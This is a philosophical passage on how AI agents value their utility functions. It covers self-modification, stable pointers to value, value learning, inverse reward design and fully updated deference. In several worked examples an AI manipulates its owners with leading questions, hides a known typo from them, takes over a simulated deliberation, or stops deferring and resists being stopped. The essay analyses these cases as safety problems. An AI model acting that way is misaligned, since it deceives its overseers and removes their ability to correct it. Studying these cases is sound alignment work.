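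He thinks an AI with the principle "Do what I want" would have the same flaw. In his example, a future is worth 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and has 20 of it, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and has 30 of it. If X is scarce and Y is something as common as iron atoms, the AI will change the programmer to want Y. Capping utility would not help, because the AI would still prefer the programmer to want something it was almost certain to obtain. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer would also forbid conversation, because conversation changes people.

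One reader suggested holding the programmer's desires fixed and letting the AI change only the quantities. Another asked whether an AI that served humanity should record people's preferences once, at startup, or update the record as they change. Recording them once gives the AI no reason to manipulate anyone's preferences, but the AI would then ignore it when people genuinely changed their minds.

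### How a program can describe itself

In the 2012 exchange, both sides took full self-understanding to mean that an agent could write its own program again from scratch. This might seem impossible. A program that contained a complete description of itself would apparently have to contain a description of that description, and so on for ever. The following instruction shows how to avoid this:

Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

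Anyone who follows the instruction prints a full copy of it. Printing the quoted phrase without quotation marks reproduces the command, and printing it again with them reproduces the quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene published a more general result in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. Let *t* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some data *x*. Then there is a program *e* such that, for every *x*:

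e(x) = t(e, x)

So *e* does whatever *t* would do if someone gave it the text of *e*. We can construct *e* in three steps:

1. For any program *p*, let s(p) be a program that has the text of *p* built in and, given *x*, runs *p* on the pair (p, x).
2. Let *q* be the program that, given (p, x), works out the text of s(p) and then computes t(s(p), x).
3. Let *e* be s(q). Given *x*, it runs *q* on (q, x), which computes t(s(q), x). Since s(q) is *e*, this is t(e, x).

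If *t* is a planning procedure that inspects a program's text before choosing an action, *e* is a planner that can inspect its own full text, including its clip counter.

A machine could also read its own memory, which shows the program as it is now, whereas a built-in text describes the program as originally written. A machine with access to both could notice that a power surge had changed its counter, and restore the original if the surge had not damaged the built-in text.

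An agent can know the complete text of its utility function and still be unsure how much utility the function assigns to a complicated future. To find out, it may have to run the function, which could take more time than the agent has.

A function is also different from a program that computes it. The function assigns an output to each input, and many programs can compute the same function. One program could count clips one at a time, while another counts the full boxes, multiplies by 100 and adds the loose clips. So a machine that wants its successor to maximise the same function doesn't have to preserve the same code.

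In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues treat programs as names for policies. An interpreter, the program that runs code, determines which policy each name stands for. The agent chooses its next policy by name, but they note that some policies must lack names. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, and each action includes a choice of the next policy, so there are always more policies than an agent could have to choose from.

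It can be hard to tell whether new code computes the old function. Suppose a new, faster clip counter stores its total in 32 bits. It matches the old counter up to 4,294,967,295 clips, then restarts from 0. No test in an ordinary factory would reveal this difference, but it would matter to a machine that planned to turn a galaxy into 10^32 clips. A theorem published by H. G. Rice in 1953 implies that no general method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

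The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes its own code only when it has proved that the change will improve its expected utility. It may therefore pass up good changes that it cannot prove are good.

### The regress objection

The Now program appears to give the machine one specific function, *f*, to maximise. But *f* is also stored somewhere, say in a cell V, and an interpreter has to run it. If someone changed V, or made the interpreter subtract instead of adding, the machine would evaluate plans differently. One could therefore object that the machine values doing well by whatever function V and the interpreter produce. On this view, the content reading is just the location reading with a different location. Adding another copy of *f* to protect V would not answer the objection, since that copy would be stored somewhere too.

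We can test this by comparing two predicted futures that have the same number of clips at every time and differ only in what V holds. The Now program gives both the same value, because it applies its present *f* to each, and *f* counts clips. If the futures differ only in the interpreter, it still gives them the same value, because it runs *f* on both with its present interpreter. A machine that valued doing well by whatever V held would have to evaluate each future with the function that V holds in that future.

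The table applies this test to the Now and Then programs, and to a Score program that values a future by the number it predicts for the register. Each entry shows whether changing only that part of a future can change the future's value.

| Program | Function in U | Copy in V | Interpreter | Number in the register |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Now | No | No | No | No |
| Then | Yes | No | No | No |
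| Score | No | No | No | Yes |

All three programs need an interpreter, but none of them evaluates a future by what the interpreter will be like in it. The Then program takes a function from the predicted future but runs it on the present interpreter.

The test has to hold the number of clips fixed, because a Now program may have an instrumental reason to protect U, just as it might protect its supply of wire.

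The objection is right that the machine's values depend on the state of V and the interpreter. People's values also depend on the state of their brains, but that does not mean parents love their neurons instead of their children. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent might wish it could change the function it is using to make its current choice, but the wish is harmless because that function was in place before the choice and the agent cannot influence it.

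This reply works for plans that the machine compares in a single round, with its storage intact. If a fault changed *f* after the machine evaluated option A but before it reached option D, the machine would be comparing numbers from two different functions, and no single function would explain its choice. The reply also assumes that we know which function a piece of code computes, which some philosophers would question.

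The test also bears on the 2012 commenter's reason for rejecting the location reading, which was that a proper utility maximiser would maximise one specific function. But the Then program also maximises a specific function:

G(w) = the number that the function in U in *w* returns for *w*

G assigns a number to every complete future and stays the same when the contents of U change. So the location reading is compatible with the machine maximising a specific function. That reading is wrong for the Now program because its code never looks up U in a predicted future.

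A machine with the Then program could have a reason to protect G. Suppose engineers plan to install the Now program before the machine overwrites U. With the Now program, the machine would make 100 clips, which G values at 100. With the Then program, it would overwrite U, which G values at 1,000,000, so it would try to stop the engineers. Bostrom's argument for preserving final goals also applies to this machine, but the goal it preserves is doing well by whatever U holds.

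### Stable pointers to value

In programming, a pointer is a stored address that a program uses to find something. In a series of posts he collected in 2019 as *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, Abram Demski asks how to give an AI a "stable pointer" to what people value, one that does not encourage the AI to tamper with whatever the pointer refers to.

He compares part of the problem to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name to talk about the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" talks about the name itself. An agent can use its utility function to evaluate futures, or it can try to maximise the output of "the function in the utility module", whichever function that module ends up containing. Using the function removes one incentive to tamper, as it does in the Now program.

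In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the designers can't write the function down and have to specify it indirectly, for example by how much a human likes a plan. Even if the agent always uses its current function, it can still benefit from manipulating the human.

Demski's example is a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns to recognise bridge-building in its world model, and not just in its camera images, it should not try to fool itself with a video of a bridge. But the description "what the humans labelled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples can't rule that description out, because humans would have to label those too. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases set in worlds where nobody is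 labelling anything.

A later post, *The Pointers Problem*, borrows his phrase and argues that the conceptual difficulty is with the "pointers", not the "values". People's utility depends on hidden variables in their own models of the world, so an AI has to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world.

Demski also describes a case in which the function never changes but the agent can still influence what it expects the function to be. An AI maximises whatever an idealised human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The society is hypothetical, but what it would decide is a fixed fact. The description of that decision resembles "the successor of 2", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a rigid designator because mathematics guarantees that it picks out the same number in every possible world. The AI can't run the whole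 deliberation, so it has to estimate the result.

Suppose the AI works out that the idealised society would contain an exact copy of it, perhaps because the society would simulate the real world, including the AI, to understand what it was deciding about. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and control the society's decisions. The copy would reason exactly as the AI does, so the AI can expect it to make the same choice. If the AI decides to take over any deliberation it finds itself in and make the verdict easy to satisfy, it should expect the society's verdict to be easy to satisfy.

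To see how this affects the AI's choice, suppose the verdict will be either a demanding function that rewards curing diseases or an easy one that gives every outcome the maximum value of 1. If the AI works on cures, the outcome will be worth 0.4 under the demanding function, and the easy verdict has a 5% chance. If it adopts the takeover policy, it will cure nothing, but the easy verdict is certain.

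| How the AI estimates the verdict | Work on cures | Takeover policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separately for each plan | 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43 | 1 |
| Once, at a 5% chance of an easy verdict | 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any effect its choice has on its estimate of its own utility function, as in the bottom row. Working on cures is then the better choice whatever fixed probability the AI gives to an easy verdict, unless it is certain of one. The designers could also try to ensure that the society never builds a copy, but he would prefer the AI's safety not to depend on what the idealised people do.

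He compares his solution to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for. The AI's choice can't cause anything in a society that doesn't exist, though it is evidence about what the copy there would do. Ignoring that evidence seems right here, but an AI that ignored all such evidence would betray its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would do better if they cooperated. The designers would therefore need to apply the rule only to the AI's estimate of its utility function, or accept losses elsewhere.

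An agent that learns its goal from people can face a similar temptation, and this case is less far-fetched than an exact copy in an imaginary society. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that such an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and that its existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process.

Suppose the example machine thinks its owners are equally likely to want clips or staples, and values each wanted item at 1. It has enough wire for 100 clips or 60 staples. If it asks a plain question, it will learn which they want, so this plan is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. It could instead ask a leading question that would make them say "clips" whichever they want. If it treats every answer as true, it values this second plan at 100 and asks the leading question. If it recognises that the answer would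 be no evidence of what they want, it values the second plan at 0.5 × 100 = 50 and asks the plain question.

Daniel Dewey, whose 2011 argument against reward boxes Hibbard discusses, also proposed an agent that learns its utility function. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to different utility functions in that future. Whether it manipulates people depends on how those probabilities would respond to evidence the agent had arranged itself. Armstrong argues that manipulation is a completely solvable problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions.

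Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to remove the incentive. One is for the machine to treat what its owners do and say as evidence about a fixed intended function. But the machine never observes that function, so the designers must supply the rule for interpreting the evidence. A rule that does not account for tampering could bring back the leading question.

The other option is to use the function the machine would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as always asking plainly. How the machine actually words its questions then doesn't affect which function applies. But the machine might ignore a real correction that its owners would not have made under the harmless policy.

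### The assassin and his master

An online puzzle about rationality raises the same difficulty with people. An assassin's utility is by definition equal to his master's. He finds a spell in his master's cabinet that can change his own utility function, and he considers using it to make his immediate death the best possible outcome, which he could easily bring about. Some would say he should leave the spell alone, because using it would greatly displease his master and so lower his own utility. Others would say he should use it, because dying would then give him the most utility possible.

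The puzzle does not specify which utility function the assassin applies to which future. To separate the possibilities, suppose he could also cast a similar spell on his master. The master's present function assigns 10 to loyal service, −5 to the assassin's death and −20 to the master being bewitched. The spell on the master would replace this function with one that always returns 1,000. The spell on the assassin would give him a function that assigns 2,000 to his own death.

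| Function the assassin applies | Serve loyally | Bewitch himself and die | Bewitch his master | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| His master's present function | 10 | −5 | −20 | Serve |
| The function his master will have | 10 | −5 | 1,000 | Bewitch his master |
| The function he himself will have | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Bewitch himself |

The middle row is the dangerous one for anyone who wants an obedient machine. Because this assassin is devoted to his master's satisfaction, he refuses to tamper with his own goal but is willing to tamper with his master.

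People seem to evaluate some changes as the Now program does and others as the Then program does. Many would happily take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake, because they expect to enjoy the juice afterwards. In the discussion of the assassin, one participant argued that such a pill leaves a person's utility function alone. If utility is the pleasure from food plus the pleasure from reading, the pill changes how much pleasure a food gives but not the formula. But the same participant noted that any change of goals could be described this way, by treating the old goals as an inner function and crediting the person with an outer function that simply returns the inner one's output.

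That outer function is G, and most people do not apply it to everything. Suppose someone offers you either $10, or $100 and a pill that stops you caring about your family, whom they will then murder. After taking the pill, you would be content and $90 richer than if you had chosen the $10. Hardly anyone would take the pill, because we judge our family's deaths by what we care about now, though we may judge a drink by how it will taste to us later.

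## Whether the designers' purpose is the agent's value

The Now and Then programs both read their utility function from the machine's memory, and neither checks whether the programmers put the right one there. Suppose the factory's stock system uses the code 4071 for paperclips and 4017 for staples. The owners ordered a machine that makes paperclips, but the programmer typed 4017 into the counter in cell U, so the machine fills the factory with staples.

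On the purpose reading, the machine still fundamentally values clips and its counter is wrongly specified, while on the content reading it values staples, whatever anyone meant to type. The same disagreement arose with option D, where the owners needed only 60 clips, but the typo shows it more clearly because nobody wanted any staples.

### Proper functions

The purpose reading may seem to confuse the machine with the people who built it. But we often say what a thing is for even when it can't do it. A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the job of pumping blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, uses these examples to argue that a thing's function depends on its history and not on its present abilities. Roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it meets one of two conditions:

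- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- It is the product of something that had F as its own proper function, and that normally achieves F by producing things of this sort.

Hearts meet the top condition. They exist today because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The bottom condition covers what Millikan calls derived functions. She holds that conscious intentions also have proper functions, which match their content. For example, the function of an intention to make tea is, roughly, to get tea made.

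The counter in U needs a derived function because it is new, with no earlier copies that ever made anything. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists such novelty as a challenge for theories that explain the content of beliefs and desires by their functions: if functions come from the history of similar things, how can a novel desire be about anything? Biologists face the same difficulty with traits that arise during one organism's life. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that even Garson, who defends a different theory, concedes that Millikan's derived functions might deal with it.

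In the typo case, Millikan's theory favours the purpose reading. The owners' intention had the function of getting clips made. Such an intention normally works by leading a programmer to write suitable code, and here it led to the counter in U. The counter therefore has the derived function of getting clips made, although it can't do so. The theory allows for this because an item produced under abnormal conditions may lack the structure it needs for its job, as when a tired programmer swaps two digits.

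The best argument for the purpose reading is that it explains how the staple counter can be a mistake. The code counts staples flawlessly, so we can call it wrong only by comparing it with something outside the code, such as what the owners ordered.

The content reading also seems to rely on people's purposes. The digits 4017 refer to staples only because the factory's staff use them that way, so someone who says that the machine values staples is already relying on facts outside the cell. One could answer that the machine's own use of the digits is enough, because its world model links 4017 to the U-shaped pieces of wire that its camera records and its arms bend. But anyone who gives this answer has to explain why the digits refer to staples and not, say, to anything that looks like a staple on camera.

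### Dennett's vending machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this difficulty with the coin detector of an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into Q. We say that Q means "quarter" and that accepting a slug is an error. According to Dennett, we can say this only because the device's designers, owners and users intend it to detect quarters. Without those intentions, we could equally say that Q means "quarter or slug" and that the device never errs.

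Suppose the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picks the detector because it will recognise quarter-balboas. American mints made the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. Dennett holds that the detector's accepting state now means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin, and that US quarters count as slugs, though nothing inside the device has changed. If the detector had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance would have meant nothing until someone saw a use for it.

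Something similar could happen to the clip machine. Suppose a staple company hears about the typo and buys the machine because it makes staples. The counter in U, which was an error in the clip factory, would now be correct even though nobody had edited it.

Dennett thinks that when two interpretations of such a state are equally well supported, no further fact settles which is right. He thinks the same about people's thoughts, because he regards people as products of natural selection much as the detector is a product of engineers. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor accept Dennett's view of the coin detector but not of people. They hold that our thoughts have definite meanings that don't depend on anyone's purposes. On both views, the meaning of a simple device's states can change when its job changes.

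### What a standard of correctness leaves unexplained

The sale of the machine also counts against the purpose reading. It changed the machine's purpose overnight from making clips to making staples, but the machine made staples both before and after. A purpose gives us a standard for calling something a malfunction, but that standard doesn't help us find out what steers the machine.

Millikan discusses a case in which scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of you. Her theory implies that the double's heart has no proper function, because it has the wrong history. An accidental double of the staple machine would have no designers and no purpose, but if someone gave it wire, it would make as many staples as the original. The original's history affects what it does today only through the physical state it produced, and the double is in the same state.

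Millikan accepts this consequence. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't, and points out that nothing so complex has ever come about by accident, so in practice a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign that it has a proper function. She also explains desires in terms of proper functions, so on her theory an accidental machine may have no desires at all. But as Petersen (2020) remarks in *Machines learning values*, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything is no less dangerous if philosophers conclude that it has no genuine values.

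Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish what a thing is *for* from what it functions *as*. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a component's function as its contribution to what the whole system can do. In that sense, clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, though they have no purpose. Millikan (2021) calls this notion of function "different but equally legitimate". The counter in U is for getting clips made, but it functions as a device that ranks outcomes by their staples.

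The counter misrepresents what the owners wanted if we judge it by their orders, but it gives the machine a different goal from theirs if we judge it by what produces the machine's choices. We use the second standard here because we want to know what an agent values when it can change its own memory, and for that we need to know what produces its choices.

Even the historical standard doesn't clearly favour clips as the value of the whole machine. Parts have proper functions as well as wholes. The planner, which compares plans, has the proper function of finding the plan that ranks highest under the function in U. It has done this perfectly, and only the counter has failed. Millikan's definition doesn't require the aim of the machine as a whole to be its owners' ultimate aim.

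Suppose next that the machine finds the original order form and learns that the owners meant clips. It can either report the typo, in which case they will correct the counter and it will make 100 clips, or keep quiet and make 100 staples. The counter scores the first plan 0 and the second 100, so the machine keeps quiet. It knows what its owners meant, but this knowledge, like its knowledge of its own code, affects only its predictions.

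Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, argues for a similar separation between moral judgement and motivation. Dung expects a superintelligent system with final goals bad for humanity to usually keep them, however well it could judge what is right. Dung rejects an objection that combines two claims, that there are objective moral facts and that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Even someone who accepted this objection would need a further argument to apply it to the staple machine, since "the programmer meant to type 4071" is not a moral judgement.

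### The evolution comparison

People may be a real example of agents who understand what they were "for" without caring. Natural selection favoured traits, such as sexual desire, that led to more surviving descendants. Yet people use contraception, and learning evolutionary biology doesn't persuade them to stop. Petersen describes reproduction as the goal nature imperfectly designed us to achieve, but denies that it is our one true final goal.

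Dennett imagines that you want to see the 25th century, so you build a robot to carry and protect a capsule in which you will hibernate until 2401. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, find its own energy and bargain with other robots. It may end up working against your interests, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to take on a different mission. Dennett compares us to this robot and our genes to the sleeper. Preserving our genes is the original reason we exist, but we can learn to ignore that purpose and choose our own highest good.

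Dennett's view supports the purpose reading only in part. He thinks that what our thoughts mean depends on what natural selection favoured, but he doesn't conclude that we value what it favoured.

The comparison with natural selection is weaker than it looks, because natural selection has no wishes. People who use contraception aren't disregarding anybody's instructions, since "reproduction" only summarises which traits tended to spread. A machine's owners can explain what they want, notice when the machine gets it wrong, and rewrite the machine.

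Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have given them a desire to spread their genes. It could only favour desires for things they could recognise, such as food, sex and the company of their children. A designer, however, can wait until a machine has a good model of what people mean by "paperclip", or even of what its owners intend, and then write a utility function that refers to it.

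Contraception is weaker evidence than people often assume. Reliable methods are very recent by evolutionary standards, so selection has had little time to respond, and many people want children. Petersen points out that enough of us still reproduce through a combination of rewards for eating, having sex and caring for the young. A clip machine that turned out the same way would often make clips but would sometimes find a way to get its reward without making any.

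The way goals arise differs too. Selection acts on genes, which affect how a brain develops, and the brain then learns from experience. The programmer of the clip machine typed a function into U, and without the typing error, the machine would have valued clips. We therefore can't infer from human evolution how often designers will fail. But human evolution refutes the claim that an agent must value whatever purpose its origins give it, or that it will come to value this purpose once it understands how it arose.

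### Petersen's argument about learning a final goal

A typo gives the machine a wrong but definite goal. Goals in ordinary language are seldom that definite. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether, under the goal "maximise paperclips", a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it would snap at first use, if it exists only in a simulation, or if there is no paper left to clip because the machine has turned it all into clips. If a clip must have a realistic chance of being useful, a paperclip maximiser is much less threatening.

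Petersen thinks that programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to learn the details. Instrumental goals are easy to learn. The machine tries mining ore, sees whether this leads to more clips, and drops it if not. But a final goal serves no further goal that the machine could test it against. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to some standard that the old goal failed to meet, and this standard then looks like the real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and so isn't learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs can't influence an agent's goals unless the agent already has some other goal.

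Yet people do seem to learn final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer more than money, and we think he has improved. Even if he wanted happiness all along and only found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that looking for the means to it is hard to distinguish from working out what it is. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making an overly abstract goal more concrete. The agent looks for the version of its goal that coheres best overall with its beliefs and its other aims. Petersen considers this standard of coherence substantial enough to guide reasoning, but too formal to be a goal itself.

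His later paper compares the task to seating guests at a wedding. Each pair of guests gets a positive or negative number for how well they get on, and the planner looks for the arrangement with the highest total. No single pair's number decides the plan, and the best plan may go against any one of them.

Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so it may be unclear whether a program that acts tomorrow is the same agent as the one that plans today or only its descendant. Bostrom suggested that for some purposes we might tell such agents apart by "teleological threads", or continuing lines of values, rather than by bodies or memories. A coherent machine aims its successors at its own goals. Petersen infers that it will also see itself as a successor, aimed at the goals of its predecessors, who include its human designers. He thinks it will therefore settle unclear cases by asking why people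 want paperclips, and will make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are bound up with those of other people, it will end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which he suggests is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from successors to predecessors is doubtful. Petersen takes most of his premises from Bostrom but says he added this one himself. A machine has a simple instrumental reason to shape its successors, because what they do will affect the number of paperclips. It can't affect what its predecessors wanted, and serving their wishes leads to more paperclips only if they wished for paperclips. A farmer can coherently hope that her grandchildren will keep the farm while ignoring her grandmother's hope that she would become a nun.

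Explicit code also leaves fewer cases undecided than words do. The mistyped counter returns some number for a 20-nanometre staple, even if the programmer never thought of one, so the machine doesn't have to settle the case by reflecting on what people want. Petersen's argument is more plausible when the goal is incomplete, as it was for de Blanc's agent, whose new model of the world lacked the objects that its utility function referred to. That agent needs a rule for how to continue. One candidate is "Do what the designers would have said", but another is de Blanc's rule, which uses the closest match between the old and new models and makes no reference to the designers.

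A coherent agent can still have terrible goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. The argument therefore depends on what the machine believes about its predecessors as well as on its consistency.

Petersen admits that a machine might have a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn, such as maximising the number of objects of a precise alloy, shape and size. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He informally estimates the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. One would expect such a figure from a chain of plausible steps. If there were six independent steps, each with an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six held would be about 30%.

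### Making the designers' goal the agent's own

Designers can write a utility function that refers to their goal by description. Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to realise the values that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The AI doesn't know what the values are, so it studies the person who wrote them and forms guesses. Its goal stays the same as its beliefs about those values change. This design escapes Hume's dilemma because the contents of the envelope are the AI's standard from the start. The AI would also have some reason to avoid harming people while it is still learning what the values are, since the envelope quite probably forbids that.

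Daniel Dewey's value learner is a general version of this design. Armstrong gives its rule for choosing an action, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible future, and *u* is a candidate utility function. The agent weights the value each candidate assigns to a future by the probability that the candidate is correct, given that future.

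Armstrong uses an example to show how much depends on the words "in that future". His agent thinks the correct utility function is equally likely to be the number of cakes or the number of deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which function is correct. If it asks, it will act on their answer, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The agent therefore asks, because its best plan without asking is to cause three deaths, which has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

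Suppose a programmer carelessly has the agent evaluate every future using its present 50% probabilities. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" is then worth only 0.5, and the deaths it would cause after hearing "death" only 1.5. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore prefers not to ask, because it evaluates its later actions using its current beliefs instead of the beliefs it would have after hearing the answer.

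The correct rule can fail as well. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its probabilities stay at 50% until it hears them. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give to a candidate function. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must then already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. He adds that the condition has to hold given any further fact, such as whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce. Otherwise the agent could still avoid learning that the harder one is right.

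### The written function as evidence

A value learner needs evidence about the intended goal, and one piece of evidence is the function that the designers wrote. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed using it in this way in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour there. It may say nothing sensible about other situations. The agent therefore treats the written function as a clue to the intended one:

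P(u | written function) ∝ P(written function | u) × P(u)

P(written function | u) ∝ exp(β × how well the written function does by *u* in the test setting)

The top line is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The bottom line expresses the assumption that designers who intend *u* tend to write functions that serve *u* in the situations they test. The number β measures how reliably they do this.

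In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the designer hadn't thought about. A robot that takes the function literally has no reason to go around the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design can tell that the function is no evidence about lava, because the setting the designer had in mind contained no lava. It is unsure whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so with cautious planning it avoids it.

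The clip machine can work in the same way. Suppose that nobody made a typo and that U holds the clip counter. The owners tested the machine in a workshop with enough wire for 50 clips or 50 staples. The machine considers three functions they might have intended, and starts by giving each a probability of one third:

- All clips: every clip is worth 1.
- Sixty clips: the first 60 are worth 1 each, and every further clip costs 1.
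- Staples: every staple is worth 1.

To keep the example simple, the programmer's only options are a clip counter and a staple counter, and β is 0.1. In the workshop, a machine that maximised the clip counter would have made 50 clips, worth 50 by either clip function and 0 by the staple function. If the owners intended either clip function, the probability that the programmer would write the clip counter is e^5/(e^5 + 1), or about 99.3%, compared with about 0.7% if they intended staples. Applying Bayes' rule gives each clip function a probability of about 49.8% and staples about 0.3%.

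The test rules out staples but can't separate the two clip functions, because a workshop that never made more than 50 clips gave no evidence about the sixty-first. The machine now moves to a factory with wire for 100. It can ask the owners what they want, at a cost of 1. Leaving out the tiny chance of staples, its options look like this:

| Option | If every clip counts | If only 60 are needed | Average | Worst case |
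|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Make 100 clips | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Make 60 and stop | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, then do as they say | 99 | 59 | 79 | 59 |

A machine that simply maximised the counter in U would make 100 clips, but this one asks. If it couldn't ask, the other two options would have the same average, and a cautious rule based on the worst case would have it stop at 60.

The method handles the typo badly. If U holds the staple counter, the same calculation gives a probability of about 98.7% that the owners intended staples. The machine assumes that people who wanted clips would almost never have written a function that made none in the workshop, but nobody ran the test. Its designers could tell it how often code is released untested. They could also let it count the order form as evidence, which would give it a reason to report the typo, unlike the plain staple machine.

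So the designers' purpose can steer an agent only if something in the agent's present program refers to it, and that program can contain mistakes. Petersen observes that value learning pushes much of the problem back to the criterion by which the agent recognises the right utility function. If the programmer mistypes that criterion, so that the machine studies the orders of the factory next door, it will learn what the neighbours want and won't treat its owners' protests as evidence about anything it values.

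### Whether the agent goes on deferring

A machine that is unsure of its owners' goal has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it has a plan that is worth 40 to them with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3, and the owners know which it is. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected worth is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. If it submits the plan and they veto it when it is bad, the expected worth is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28. In general, if X is the plan's worth to the owners, submitting it is worth the average of max(X, 0). That is never less than the machine could get by deciding for itself, provided that the owners judge correctly and asking them doesn't reduce the plan's worth.

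This reason weakens as the machine learns. After years of watching its owners, it may put the chance that such a plan is bad at 0.1%. Going ahead without approval is then worth 39.9 points, and submitting the plan is worth 39.96. If waiting for approval loses even 1 point, the machine stops submitting plans. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

This can happen while the machine is still uncertain. Suppose it has used all the evidence and is only 70% sure that the plan is good, but the owners can't tell either. Their veto would then add no information, so the machine goes ahead for an expected value of 10, even if they would like it to wait.

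This is harmless if the owners' real goal was among the machine's candidates, because a machine that has learned that goal correctly will do what they want without asking, and needless approvals only slow it down. But if the owners want only blue clips, which was not one of the three candidates in the example, that goal started with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The machine would settle on the best of three wrong goals. When the owners rushed in to stop it, it might conclude from its long study of them that they were making a mistake.

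Designers could give some probability to a much wider range of goals, so that the true one is included. This helps, but the machine also needs assumptions about how people's words and actions reflect their goals, and those may be wrong too. If it believes its owners are far more reliable than they are, it will treat their mistakes as instructions and become confident about their goals too soon.

Another reply is that the owners may value their ability to correct the machine as an end in itself. A machine that learned this would have a reason to keep deferring, even when it was sure about clips. But it would have to learn this preference, and weigh it correctly against the owners' other preferences, by the same method that might have gone wrong elsewhere.

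Armstrong describes a design that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. His "indifferent" agent maximises one function until its programmers make an approved change, and another function afterwards, and it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the change. One way to do this is to compensate the agent for what it would lose. If the staple machine expects to make 1,000 more staples if the owners leave it alone and 10 if they correct the counter, it receives a credit of 990 when they correct it. It then has no reason to hide the typo or build a barricade. It also has no reason to reveal the typo, and it would not spend any wire on repairing the owners' correction terminal if that broke down.

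## What code, behaviour and tests can show about an agent's value

Suppose an inspector without a manual has to find out what the clip machine values. The inspector can watch it work, read its code, or change something and see how it responds.

If the machine can't write to U or to the register, the content, location and score readings rank all its plans identically, so watching it can't show which reading is correct. An inspector who starts out 80% confident in the content reading and 10% confident in each of the other two should have the same confidence in each after ten years of watching.

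Watching the machine is more useful for testing whether it values the purpose it was built for. If it knows that its owners need only 60 clips and makes 100 anyway, it isn't aiming at what they need. Giving it write access to its memory would also make watching more informative, but only if it understood that it could use that access to change U. A machine that never overwrites U might value clips, or it might value its score and not have discovered that it can write to memory.

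Inspecting the code is quicker if the machine has an explicit program. The Now program copies the function in U before it compares plans, and the Then program looks up the function U would hold in each predicted future, so a few lines are enough to distinguish the content reading from the location reading. But the inspector has to know what those lines compute, and Kripke argued that a machine's physical states do not determine this.

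### Kripke on what a machine computes

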